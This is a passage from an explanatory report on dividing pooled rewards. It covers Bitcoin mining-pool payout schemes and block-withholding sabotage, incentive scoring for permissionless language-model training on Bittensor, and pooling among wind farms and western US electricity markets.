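| Miner or pool | Blocks expected | Standard deviation, relative to average income |
|---|---|---|
| One such machine | 0.0009 | 3,400% |
| Pool with 1% of all power | 43 | 15% |
| Pool with 25% of all power | 1,080 | 3% |

Joining even the smaller pool removes nearly all of the risk. In money, though, a pool's coalition value is just the sum of what its members could expect to earn outside it. Members gain only because they prefer a regular income, for instance to pay for electricity.

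### Paying for partial solutions

A pool has to know how much work each member does, even though most members will never find a block. *Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems* (Rosenfeld, 2011) describes the usual method, in which members also submit partial solutions, numbers that meet a much easier version of the condition. Nobody can find partial solutions without looking for full ones, so counting them measures each member's work. This is far simpler than measuring what somebody contributes to training a model.

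If one partial solution in D is also a full one, and a block earns B, each partial solution is worth B/D on average. The obvious rule is to divide each reward in proportion to the partial solutions that members have submitted since the pool's last block. But this invites members to switch pools. The more partial solutions have accumulated, the more ways the pool will have to split the next reward, while the block itself is no closer. By Rosenfeld's formula, the expected payment for a new partial solution falls as follows:

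| Partial solutions since the last block, as a fraction of D | Expected payment, relative to B/D |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.01 |
| 43.5% | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.60 |
| 200% | 0.36 |

A member can therefore mine for the pool until the count reaches 43.5% of D, then mine elsewhere until the pool finds a block. This strategy earns 28% more than steady mining, at the expense of loyal members, who could lose up to 43%. If everyone followed it, every pool with this rule would eventually pass 43.5% and stop permanently.

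Rosenfeld proves that no clever weighting can fix this. If a rule divides a fixed reward among those who worked since the last block, switching is unprofitable only if the whole reward goes to the member who found the block, which is the same as mining alone. Pools have two main ways around this result:

- Pay per last N shares. ("Share" is the miners' word for a partial solution.) Each block's reward goes to the last N partial solutions, even if the pool has found other blocks in the meantime. Timing no longer matters, apart from changes in difficulty or reward, which a refined version handles. Members still bear some risk. If N equals D, 37% of partial solutions never earn anything, while 26% earn more than once.
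- Pay per share. The operator pays B/D, minus a fee, for every partial solution at once, and keeps the rewards for all blocks. Members have almost no risk, because the operator takes it all.

An operator that pays per share needs a reserve for unlucky periods. To keep the probability of bankruptcy below δ with a fee of f, the reserve must be at least

B × ln(1/δ) / (2f)

SpiderPool, a large pool, normally charges a 4% fee, but Compass Mining (2026) announced a special rate of 1% for its customers. To keep the risk of bankruptcy at one in a thousand, an operator needs a reserve of 86 block rewards with a 4% fee and 345 with a 1% fee, even if it has no other costs. The required reserve doesn't depend on the pool's size, so a large pool can spread it over more members.

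Some early pools tried to do without a reserve by postponing payments when luck was bad. Rosenfeld shows that their debts would sooner or later exceed any limit. Members would then leave, which would delay payment for the rest and drive them out too.

Pool operators have taken on more of the risk over time. *Diversification Across Mining Pools* (2019) reports that pay per last N shares was the most popular payout method, but *All-out Attack* (Doger and Ulukus, 2026) reports that most large pools now pay per share.

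### Why some miners could always gain by moving

Pooling raises average income slightly, because news of a block takes time to spread. If two miners find a block within seconds of each other, only one block enters the permanent record, and the other earns nothing. Each miner keeps building on its own block until it hears of another, so the larger pool's block is more likely to win. TokenPost's *Bitcoin Mining Concentration Triggers Rare 2-Block Chain Reorganization* describes an extreme case from March 2026, in which the largest pool, Foundry USA, found seven blocks in a row, and two valid blocks from its competitors AntPool and ViaBTC went unrewarded.

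Lewenberg, Bachrach and colleagues (2015), in *Bitcoin Mining Pools*, model this as a coalition game. The total reward is fixed, so what one pool gains, others lose, and a coalition's value depends on how everyone else is grouped. They prove that if no miner has half the power or more, and the largest pool always earns more than its proportional share, then no partition is stable, however the pools divide their income. The argument is short:

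1. Income and power both add up to 100%, so at least one miner must receive at least its proportional share.
2. The remaining miners together receive at most their proportional share, and they hold more than half of the power.
3. If they form a pool without that miner, it will be the largest and earn more than its proportional share. They can divide the income so that all of them gain.

Suppose three miners each have a third of the computing power, and any two of them would earn 70% of all rewards as a pool. If all three pool together and divide the rewards equally, two of them can leave to form their own pool and earn 35% each. The miners then bid endlessly for partners, as Maschler's three players do.

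In the theorem, any group of miners can leave their pools and combine. Lewenberg and colleagues also prove a version in which only two pools at a time can regroup, or one can split. This version needs a further assumption, that the two smallest pools always gain by merging. Both assumptions hold in their model if communication within pools is fast enough.

In practice, the gain from moving is tiny. If one miner has 55% of the power, another has 45%, and news takes two seconds to travel between them, the formula gives the larger one 55.02% of the rewards. A difference in pool fees can easily outweigh that. Lewenberg and colleagues acknowledged that the effect is small when blocks are infrequent, but expected it to grow if Bitcoin had to handle many more transactions.

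### Sabotage from within

A full solution is valid only for the pool that set the task, so a member that finds one can't claim the reward for itself. But it can throw full solutions away and still collect payment for its partial ones, without ever earning the pool anything.

If the pool divides only what it earns, a saboteur with 5% of its computing power costs every member, including the saboteur, 5% of their income. Under pay per share, the operator bears the loss. An operator charging a 2% fee would lose 3% of the value of every partial solution it paid for.

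Rosenfeld concluded that this kind of sabotage harms others without benefiting the saboteur. But Courtois and Bahack showed in *On Subversive Miner Strategies and Block Withholding Attack in Bitcoin Digital Currency* (2014) that a saboteur who also mines elsewhere can profit. When miners discard blocks, the network lowers the difficulty to restore the usual pace of new blocks, which makes all other mining more profitable.

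### The miner's dilemma

Eyal (2014), in *The Miner's Dilemma*, asks what happens if pools do this to each other. Suppose pools 1 and 2 each have a quarter of all computing power, and the other half belongs to miners outside both. Each pool divides what it earns among its members. Pool 1 secretly registers a fifth of its machines, or 5% of all power, as members of pool 2, where they discard every full solution. Once the difficulty has adjusted:

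1. The remaining 95% of the power earns all the rewards. Pool 1 still mines for itself with 20%, so it earns 0.20/0.95, or 21.05% of the total.
2. Pool 2 earns 0.25/0.95, or 26.32%. It divides this among 30% of the power, since it counts the saboteurs as members. They receive a sixth, or 4.39%, and pass it on to pool 1.
3. Pool 1 ends up with 25.44% instead of 25%, a gain of about 1.8% per machine. Pool 2's own members keep 21.93%, a loss of 12.3%.

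Everyone outside the two pools earns 5.3% more. If pool 2 does the same to pool 1, the changes in income per machine for pools 1 and 2 are:

| | Pool 2 refrains | Pool 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 refrains | 0, 0 | −12.3%, +1.8% |
| Pool 1 attacks | +1.8%, −12.3% | −11.1%, −11.1% |

Each pool does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If pool 2 refrains, pool 1 gains 1.8% by attacking. If pool 2 attacks, pool 1 loses 11.1% by attacking too and 12.3% by refraining. So both attack, and both earn less than if neither did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

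If the pools can also choose how many machines to send, then in the only equilibrium each sends about 15% and loses 8.1%. Eyal shows that peace is never an equilibrium of a single round, however many pools there are. With two pools, both lose in equilibrium unless one has more than half of all the computing power.

The miners outside the two pools gain what the pools lose, earning 8.1% more. If four equal pools held all the computing power and attacked each other equally, none would lose income, because the total reward is fixed. They would still waste power that could otherwise help secure the network.

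The temptation is stronger if the victim pays per share. In the example, pool 1's machines would then all earn 5.3% more, including those inside pool 2, and pool 2's operator would pay out 20% more than it took in. Doger and Ulukus prove more generally that honest miners gain at least as much per machine as the saboteur, and that the operator bears the whole loss. They find that Rosenfeld's conclusion holds only while the difficulty stays the same. However, an operator losing that much would soon look for the cause or run out of money.

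### When repeated play restores restraint

Real pools meet every day, so a pool that attacks now has to reckon with retaliation. Suppose both pools refrain until one attacks, and then both attack forever. The best possible attack gains the first pool 1.9% for one period and costs it 8.1% in every later period. If a pool values each period's income at d times that of the period before, restraint pays when

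1.9 ≤ 8.1 × d / (1 − d)

This holds if d is at least 0.19, so even a very impatient pool would refrain.

The threat works only if the victim knows whom to punish. A pool can detect sabotage by comparing the number of full solutions with the number of partial ones. A pool that expects 1,000 blocks a month will usually find between about 940 and 1,060, so the shortfall of a sixth in the example would be obvious, but a pool that expects only ten could easily mistake it for bad luck. Identifying the saboteur is much harder, because nobody would be suspicious if a machine that should find one block in 95 years found none.

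If there were only two pools, each would suspect the other of an attack, but with twenty, the victim may retaliate against the wrong pool or not at all. A patient pool that expects to be caught either quickly or never stands to gain 1.9% if it is never caught and lose 8.1% if it is, so attacking is profitable on average when the chance of being caught is below about 19%.

*An Eye for an Eye* (2019) proposes a retaliation strategy that lets pools return to cooperation after a conflict. It also accounts for a newer form of sabotage. With this sabotage, the single-round game no longer resembles the prisoner's dilemma, so strategies that work in the prisoner's dilemma may fail for mining pools.

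Rosenfeld suggests that the operator keep a secret number that determines which partial solutions are also full ones. Members couldn't recognise full solutions, so they couldn't selectively discard them, but the scheme would require changing Bitcoin itself. Pools can already set test tasks with known answers, though Rosenfeld considers such tests unreliable.

### Incidents and the size of pools

The best-known victim is the pool Eligius, which announced in 2014 that it had lost 300 bitcoins to sabotage, according to Doger and Ulukus. Other pools were probably sabotaged too. *We need to fix the block withholding attack* (Multipool Admin, 2015) quotes a developers' discussion in which Peter Todd wrote that other pools had told him in confidence that they had had the same problem. Emin Gün Sirer replied that victims might stay silent because an attack makes them less profitable than other pools.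 Multipool Admin disagreed, arguing that an attack at least explains poor earnings and could happen to any pool.

Eyal inferred from the small number of reports that attacks were rare, perhaps because pools had an explicit or tacit agreement. Members of a pool under attack would notice their lower income, so a long attack would be hard to hide. That argument is weaker today because members paid per share don't lose income, so only the operator sees the loss. If victims also prefer to keep quiet, the small number of reports is poor evidence that attacks are rare.

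Pools also have reasons other than retaliation not to attack. The attacker in the example loses 3.3% until the difficulty adjusts, which takes about two weeks, and then needs another four weeks to recover the loss. If pool 2 charged a 4% fee, pool 1's gain from attacking would fall from 1.8% to 1.1%. An attacker also needs members it can trust, since a disloyal one could mine honestly for the other pool and keep the income.

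Eyal expected miners to move to small private pools that admit only trusted members if attacks became common, which would make Bitcoin less dependent on a few operators. The three largest pools still find most blocks. In one week of November 2014, three pools found just over half of all blocks. In a week around October 2026, Hashrate Index's *Top Bitcoin Mining Pools* put Foundry USA at 26.6%, AntPool at 21.0% and F2Pool at 16.4%, or 64% together. Luck affects weekly figures, but D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization* gives the top three 58% over a year. MARA Pool, which b10c's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* describes as the only private pool among that year's top five, had 3.8% in the October figures. *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns* (Brooks, 2026) reported that Binance would close its pool in November and that its miners would probably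 move to larger ones.

Having fewer pools makes it easier to identify an attacker and to keep a tacit agreement. But a pool with more than half of all computing power could ignore everyone else's blocks and take control of Bitcoin. The pool GHash.IO passed that mark for a day in June 2014. After protests from the Bitcoin community, it reduced its power and promised to stay below half.

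## Strangers paid to train a language model together

A Bitcoin pool can measure its members' work by counting partial solutions, but work on a language model can't be counted so simply. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) proposes Gauntlet, a scoring system for paying anonymous owners of graphics processors to train one model together over the internet. Anyone can join without approval, so Gauntlet must handle contributors who copy others, do nothing or register under several names.

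The money comes from Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that the former Google engineer Jacob Steeves founded in 2019. Its currency, TAO, had a market value of $2.7 billion in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Bittensor consists of subnets, each of which pays for a particular AI task in newly issued tokens. According to *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025), 41% of a subnet's tokens go to the contributors, 41% to the validators who score their work, and 18% to the subnet's owner. The contributors therefore divide new tokens, which are worth only what investors will pay for them, rather than their model's earnings. Members of most other pools in this report would divide what the pool earns.

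### How Gauntlet scores an update

Training proceeds in rounds, as in federated learning, but the training text is public and the contributors supply computing power. In each round, every contributor publishes an update, which is a set of proposed changes to the shared model. A validator scores the updates. The updates from the 15 highest-scoring contributors are then combined with equal weight, and everyone applies the result.

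The main score depends on the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ is the current model, Δ is the contributor's update, D is a random sample of text and β is a small step size. The score is how much the update reduces the loss, so a harmful update gets a negative score.

These scores fluctuate a lot between rounds, even for a contributor that always works the same way. In the first live run, the validators could also compare only five contributors per round. Rankings within a round are more reliable, so the validators turn these rankings into a running rating with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

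A contributor could still get a good rating by copying someone else's update, or by registering twice and submitting the same update under both names. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each contributor its own portion of text in every round. Training on a text usually reduces the loss on that text more than on other text. The validator compares the two reductions and keeps a running average:

μ(new) = γ × μ(old) + (1 − γ) × s

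where s is +1 if the update helps more on the assigned text and −1 if it helps more on random text, and γ determines how slowly the average changes. A contributor that passes this test 90% of the time averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A copied update has no connection with the copier's assigned text, so the copier passes about half the time and averages 0. The total score is

PeerScore = μ × rating

so even an excellent copied update earns a score of about zero. Contributors may train on additional text, and Gauntlet rewards them if this improves their updates.

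Quicker checks cover more contributors. An update must arrive within a short time window and have the right format, and its sender must still be working on the same model as everyone else. Each contributor sends a few numbers from its model so that the validator can check this last condition. The validator divides the average difference between these numbers and its own by the size of one training step, which shows roughly how many steps apart the two models are. A contributor more than three steps away fails. Each failed check multiplies μ by 0.75, so five in a row cut the score by about three quarters.

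### Squared rewards and multiple identities

The validator squares the scores to determine each contributor's share of the pay:

share = (PeerScore − lowest PeerScore)² / (sum of the same expression over all contributors)

Suppose somebody owns ten processors, and the amount by which a contributor's score exceeds the lowest score is proportional to its computing power. Suppose also that the other contributors' squared scores add up to 100.

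| How the owner registers | Owner's squared scores | Owner's share |
|---|---|---|
| One identity with ten processors | 10² = 100 | 100/200 = 50% |
| Two identities with five each | 2 × 5² = 50 | 50/150 = 33% |
| Ten identities with one each | 10 × 1² = 10 | 10/110 = 9% |

Without the square, the ten processors would earn the same in all three cases.

The assumption that scores are proportional to computing power may not hold, because Gauntlet's ratings come from rankings. If ten processors together scored only three times as high as one, running them under a single identity would give a squared score of 9, while running each under its own identity would give a total of 10, so splitting would earn more. Squaring deters splitting only if scores grow faster than the square root of computing power. In a simulation by Lidin and colleagues, a contributor that trained on twice as much text got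 a clearly higher rating, but they don't say how ratings grow with computing power.

Subtracting the lowest score creates another opportunity to cheat. If three contributors score 5, 4 and 3, subtracting 3 and squaring gives 4, 1 and 0, so the second contributor gets 20% of the pay. If the second contributor also registers an idle identity that scores 0, the published formula gives 25, 16, 9 and 0, and the second contributor's share rises to 32%. An open network probably has some idle accounts already, in which case adding another would not help. But an identity that deliberately failed the copying test could get a negative score and lower the minimum further.

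Squaring also rewards mergers, because two equal owners double their combined squared score by putting their hardware under one identity. Lidin and colleagues want a few strong contributors rather than many weak ones, which makes training easier to coordinate but works against their aim of letting anyone take part.

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a different design for another Bittensor subnet. The subnet previously paid everything to the winner, which led contributors to hoard their models. Under IOTA, each contributor trains only one part of the model and receives a fixed amount for each piece of work, so neither splitting nor merging changes its pay. Validators check contributors without warning by repeating some of their work and comparing the results. This makes cheating harder but also prevents contributors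 from using better training methods of their own. Quinque and colleagues also designed a way to assign credit based on the Shapley value, but left it out of the first release.

### Two live runs

The first live run of Gauntlet trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) over 20,000 rounds. Lidin and colleagues compared it with a model trained conventionally on 120 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The two scored almost the same on three standard tests: 51.0% each on HellaSwag, 71.4% and 71.9% on PIQA, and 59.2% and 58.9% on ARC-Easy. In the first half of the Gauntlet run, the loss fell faster than in the conventional one, perhaps because contributors processed more text than the standard script required. They may have processed as many as 200 billion tokens in total, so the pool could have needed considerably more computing power to reach the same result.

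The second run was much larger. The TAO Daily, a news site about Bittensor, reported its launch in September 2025, and the results appeared in March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Every contributor needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which ruled out home computers. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication. Contributors kept the communication short by compressing their updates by a factor of more than 146.

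On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round, and the validator accepted 16.9 of them, with a limit of 20. The extra contributors could quickly replace anyone who dropped out, but almost a third of the updates went unused. Participation was also lower than planned, so the team had to extend the training schedule.

At least 70 identities contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants because an identity can change hands. But one owner can hold several identities, so the number of independent owners may have been smaller.

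The table compares the model with two that their developers trained in ordinary data centres (test results in percent).

| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion parameters) | Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
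| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B is about as good as K2 and slightly worse than Llama 2 on average, though it was trained on less text than either. But Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and the paper on K2 dates from January 2025. As Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449*, people would have been pleased to use such a model in 2023 or 2024, but it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026". It beats both models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only because of a final training phase on about 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text. Before that phase it scored 62.5%, lower than either.

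Covenant-72B was a big improvement on earlier models trained over the internet. Two of these, trained only by approved contributors, scored 32.7% and 24.2% on MMLU. The run shows that paid strangers can train a large and reasonably good model, and that enough of them will stay for months. It is weaker evidence that Gauntlet can withstand determined cheating, because nobody knows how many contributors tried. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a saboteur could escape detection, or do damage with a single bad update before the saboteur's score falls. To limit this damage, they scale the updates so that no single one can dominate.

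### Who checks the validator?

Lidin and colleagues don't prove that honest work is an equilibrium. Contributors also have to trust the scorer, because in the 2025 version of Gauntlet, the validator with the largest stake (tokens deposited as security) chooses which contributors' updates count.

When several validators score the same contributor, Bittensor caps each score at the highest level that validators with at least half of the stake support. If validators with 60% of the stake give a contributor 0.1 and the rest give 0.9, every score counts as 0.1, so a minority can't inflate the result. But if the 60% give 0.9 to a friend and the rest give 0.1, the cap is 0.9, no score is lowered, and the weighted average is 0.58. Validators also earn more when they agree with the majority, which tempts them to copy each other's scores instead of testing the updates.

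In *Rationally Analyzing SHELBY*, Crystal, Goren and Kominers (2025) examine the same difficulty in a storage network whose providers keep pieces of customers' files and audit one another. They first suppose that nobody checks the auditors. In the only equilibrium without randomised strategies, no provider stores anything or audits anyone, and all of them report that every audit succeeded.

Shelby's solution is to inspect a few of the reports. The blockchain occasionally demands the cryptographic proof behind a successful audit, and an auditor that can't supply it loses part of its deposit. An auditor that skips an audit and reports success saves the cost c. In the model, this backfires only if the provider's proof was faulty, with probability ε, and the blockchain inspects the report, with probability p. If the penalty is t and the reward for reporting success is r, skipping audits doesn't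 pay when

ε × p × t ≥ ε × (1 − p) × r + c

The left side is the expected penalty, and the right side is the expected reward for false reports that escape inspection, plus the cost saved. Shelby's engineers estimate that an audit costs about $0.0000001 and pays five times as much, and that the blockchain inspects one report in 5,000. If 1% of proofs are faulty, a penalty of about 5 cents is enough. Crystal and colleagues assume a penalty of at least $1,000. They prove that honest behaviour is the only equilibrium if storage and auditing also pay more than they cost.

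They also prove that honest storage withstands collusion by fewer than half of the providers. Outsiders form a majority in every audit, so each colluder still has to store its data to get paid. The colluders can save only the cost of auditing each other, which is at most c times the square of their number. For 40 providers, that is $0.00016 per round of audits. Even this gain requires a binding agreement, because otherwise no plan makes every member of the group better off. A small change to the protocol, requiring auditors to commit to the proofs they have received when they submit their reports, would remove the gain.

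The proof assumes that each provider is a separate player, so it doesn't cover one owner who secretly controls more than half of them. Shelby relies on deposits to make this expensive, and Crystal and colleagues leave open how well the two protections work together. Two of these researchers have ties to the project. Goren works for Aptos Labs, which helped create Shelby, and Kominers works for an investor in Aptos.

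Gauntlet could not simply adopt the same solution, because a storage proof is either valid or invalid, while a validator can only estimate how useful an update is. An honest contributor may also have a bad round. IOTA repeats the work, which comes closer to a definite check.

### What Bittensor's rewards depend on

Lui and Sun studied how well Bittensor's payments reflect performance, using daily records of about 121,000 accounts in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. The table shows typical correlations within a subnet. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect relationship, and 0 would be no relationship.

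| | Validators | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance and reward | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0 |

Lui and Sun conclude that Bittensor mainly rewards stake and should reward quality more. Bittensor ties validators' rewards to their stake by design, but the conclusion is less certain for contributors, because the payment formula they describe uses the validators' stakes, not the contributor's own. A contributor that leaves past earnings on deposit will have both a high stake and high rewards, even if its stake doesn't increase its rewards. The measure of performance is also based on how far validators agree about a contributor, which isn't necessarily how good its work is.

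Their figures on concentration are more worrying. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held 90% of the stake, and in over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts held a majority. A few large holders could therefore control the scores. Lui and Sun, who work for another company in decentralised AI, propose capping the stake that counts for each account at the 88th percentile. They calculate that a majority would then require about 20% of accounts. But this assumes that large holders keep their tokens in one account. A cap gives them a strong reason to spread their stake over many accounts, which Gauntlet's squared rewards are meant to discourage among contributors.

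The data end just before Bittensor introduced a separate market for each subnet's token, so the correlations may since have changed.

### The organiser leaves

Gauntlet can easily replace a contributor that leaves, but in April 2026 the organiser, Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, announced that it was quitting Bittensor. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of controlling the network while presenting it as decentralised, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare claimed that Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant's subnets and put pressure on the company by selling tokens. TAO fell by 15% within two hours.

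The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend payments. He said that Covenant's subnets were not running and that he had sold some of his tokens in them, which changed their payments as anyone's sale would. Both accounts may be partly true, since a large holder can reduce a subnet's income by selling, without any special powers. Steeves did not respond to the claim that he controls the three-person group that approves network upgrades.

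Covenant AI also sold tokens. Alliance News' *Astrid Intelligence positive despite Bittensor volatility* (2026) mentions a "prominent subnet operator" that sold a significant part of its holdings after leaving, and The TAO Daily puts Covenant's sales at $10 million. Dare said the company would continue its work elsewhere. In OpenAgents' *OAPN #3*, a rival project claims that some people connected with Covenant's subnet have since moved to it.

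Bittensor changed its ownership rules in July. Previously, an owner could abandon a subnet and still collect 18% of its tokens (Learn Bittensor, *Conviction*). Now others can take over a subnet that is more than a year old by locking up its tokens. Once the locked tokens, weighted by how long their holders have committed them, exceed 10% of the total, the holder with the greatest weight becomes the owner (Arbos 2026, *The V431 Upgrade*). This makes it easier to replace an absent owner, but it can also let someone with a small fraction of the tokens take over an active subnet. The existing owner has an advantage because its locked tokens count in full immediately, while other holders' tokens take months to approach full weight. The same upgrade made each subnet's income depend on the average market price of its token, with a deduction if the subnet destroys tokens meant for contributors. Contributors'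 total pay therefore depends on what investors expect, and their scores determine only how that pay is divided among them.

Steeves rebuilt Covenant's former subnet within days under the name Teutonic, and replaced pooled training with a contest. Contributors separately try to improve the current best model, and a challenger model replaces it only if it has a clearly lower loss on a common sample of text. This avoids measuring each contributor's part in a joint update, but each contributor must be able to train the whole model alone, and the subnet doesn't use the work of those who fail. Only 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded between June and August 2026, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

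The winning model has 8.6 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as Covenant-72B, but beats it on 10 of 11 tests, with 75.3% on MMLU. The two projects used different model designs and training data, so this doesn't prove that contests work better than pooling. Contributors to Teutonic could also choose their own training text, and the project hasn't documented whether anyone checked it for test questions.

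## Electric utilities choosing between two shared markets

Wind farms that sell their power together divide what they actually earn, unlike contributors to Gauntlet, who divide newly issued tokens. In the standard model, the wind farms can always divide their earnings so that no group has a reason to leave. Pools of electric utilities are harder to hold together. Utilities in the western United States are splitting between two rival markets, and one of the region's largest power sellers chose one in 2025 but is now considering the other.

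### Wind farms that sell together

A wind farm usually sells its power a day ahead, before anyone knows how hard the wind will blow. If it then produces less than it sold, it has to pay for the difference. *Coalitional Aggregation of Wind Power* (Baeyens, Bitar and colleagues, 2013) shows that independent producers can raise their average profit by making a single joint offer, because one farm's surplus can cover another's shortfall.

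Suppose a coalition sells C megawatt-hours for a certain hour at a price p, and then produces w. Its profit is

p × C − q × max(C − w, 0) − λ × max(w − C, 0)

where q is the penalty for each missing megawatt-hour and λ the penalty for each surplus one. The wind is free, so there are no running costs. The coalition value is the average profit when the members choose C as well as they can. If q is at least as high as p, the best C is the amount that output stays below with probability (p + λ)/(q + λ). A higher penalty for shortfalls therefore calls for a more cautious offer.

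An earlier version of the paper, *Wind Energy Aggregation*, gives an example in which producers 1 and 2 each generate either 1 or 2 megawatt-hours, with equal probability and independently of each other. The price is 0.5, the penalty for a shortfall is 1, and a surplus costs nothing. Alone, each producer earns 0.5 on average, whether it sells 1, 2 or anything in between. Suppose each sells 1.5. They then take in 1.5 in total, the same as if they had sold 3 together, but they pay different penalties:

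| Output of the two producers | Probability | Total penalty, selling separately | Total penalty, selling together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The average penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the two earn a total of 1.25 instead of 1. If their wind always rose and fell together, the case in the middle row would never occur and they would gain nothing.

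Now add producer 3, whose output always equals producer 2's, perhaps because the two are neighbors. Producers 2 and 3 earn only 1 as a pair, producers 1 and 3 earn 1.25, and all three earn 1.75. The only division in the core gives 0.75 to producer 1 and 0.5 to each of the others. Producer 1 gets the whole gain because only its wind differs from the others'. The Shapley value would give producer 1 0.67 and the others 0.54 each, so producers 1 and 2 would receive 1.21 together, less than the 1.25 they could earn as a pair.

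### Why the core is never empty

The proof uses two properties of the coalition value. A coalition that sells a fraction of its output earns that fraction of its value, and two outputs sold together earn at least as much as they would separately.

The section on cloud providers described a test for a non-empty core in which the parties divide their time among several coalitions. For wind farms, suppose every coalition S sells a fraction α(S) of its members' output, with the fractions for each producer adding up to 1. Half the output earns half as much, so the coalitions earn Σ α(S) × v(S) in total, and together they sell exactly the output of all producers. Selling it in a single offer would earn at least as much, so wind farms always pass the test. Cloud providers can fail it because servers come in whole units.

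This version of the model assumes that all the farms feed into the grid at one point. *Optimal sharing of quantity risk for a coalition of wind power producers* (2012) extends it to farms at different points, where prices can differ. The core is still non-empty in this case.

The result concerns average profits, so a member may still do worse on a particular day. Suppose producers 1 and 2 split each hour's profit equally. A producer that sold 1 megawatt-hour on its own would earn 0.5 every time. In the pool it gets 0.25 when both have little wind and 0.75 otherwise. Its average is higher, at 0.625, but a few calm weeks might tempt it to leave, as Baeyens and colleagues acknowledge.

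*Indirect Mechanism Design for Efficient and Stable Renewable Energy Aggregation* (2018) proposes payments under which no group would have done better by leaving, however the wind turned out. This holds only if a group that leaves keeps selling the same total amount as before. A real group would choose a new amount to suit its own output.

### What a day-ahead market pools

Utilities have more to pool than wind farms do. The western grid is divided into 38 areas, each with a balancing authority, the company or agency that has to keep supply and demand in balance there. Outside California, these authorities have traditionally traded with one another through individual deals. A utility might run its own gas plant because it didn't know about cheaper hydropower two areas away, or couldn't arrange the transmission in time.

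In a day-ahead market, members submit offers from their power plants, submit their expected demand for every hour of the next day, and make transmission lines available. The operator calculates the cheapest way to meet everyone's demand without overloading any line. Members pool decisions about which plants to run, but they keep their plants and remain responsible for reliability in their own areas.

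The gains reach members through prices. Suppose one utility can generate 100 more megawatt-hours from its dams at $20 each, and another would otherwise run a gas plant at $50. Using the hydropower saves $3,000. If both face a price of $35, each gains $1,500. If the line between them is full, however, prices differ by location. The seller might receive $20 and the buyer pay $50, and the market operator would collect the $3,000 difference. The operator pays this money, called congestion rent, to companies with rights to use the line.

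The rules on prices and congestion rent determine how the gains are divided among members, without anyone calculating Shapley values. Whoever can change those rules can move money from one member to another.

To save money, a member could also defect by arranging too few power plants of its own and relying on the others during a heatwave. Both markets therefore require members to show each day that they have enough supply.

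### Two markets and their members

Western utilities have pooled resources on a smaller scale since 2014. That year the California Independent System Operator, or California ISO, which runs the grid for about 80% of California, opened its real-time market to other areas. The expanded market, called the Western Energy Imbalance Market, corrects small differences between supply and demand during the day. By May 2026 it had 22 participants and covered about 80% of electricity demand in the West.

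Utilities are now choosing between two day-ahead markets. The California ISO runs the Extended Day-Ahead Market (EDAM), which went live on 1 May 2026. The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator based in Arkansas, is preparing Markets+, which will have its own real-time market. A utility that joins Markets+ will therefore leave the California ISO's real-time market.

The membership information below comes from California ISO's *EDAM is live* and later announcements, and from Bonneville Power Administration's *Bonneville’s proposed decision to join the Southwest Power Pool’s Markets+* (2026).

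| Start | EDAM | Markets+ |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | California ISO, PacifiCorp, Portland General Electric | – |
| 2027 | Los Angeles, Balancing Authority of Northern California, Public Service Company of New Mexico, Turlock | Arizona Public Service, Salt River Project, Tucson Electric Power, Powerex, Xcel Colorado |
| 2028 | Imperial Irrigation District, BHE Montana | Puget Sound Energy, Tacoma Power, Chelan County, Grant County |

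NV Energy has also agreed to join EDAM, according to California ISO's *NV Energy signs agreement to join Extended Day-Ahead Market*. Some utilities kept both options open for a while. Public Service Company of New Mexico appears on a March 2026 list of organisations helping to develop Markets+, although it is joining EDAM.

EDAM charges no exit fee, and utilities that don't join can stay in the real-time market. But switching takes time, because a member has to adapt its software, rates and customer contracts. When Bonneville proposed in March 2026 to join Markets+, it set a start date two and a half years later.

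### What the studies predict

The Bonneville Power Administration is a federal agency that sells power from 31 dams and a nuclear plant in the Pacific Northwest. It also operates more than 15,000 miles of high-voltage lines, so its choice affects nearly everybody else in the region.

Supporters of EDAM commissioned a study from the consultancy Brattle, which estimated that Bonneville would gain $65 million a year in EDAM, while its costs would rise by $83 million a year in Markets+. Portland General Electric, a neighbouring utility, estimated its own gains in each market. When it began trading in EDAM in October 2026, it expected to save about $14 million a year, according to its *PGE Launches Day-Ahead Energy Market Operations, Unlocking New Savings for Customers* (2026).

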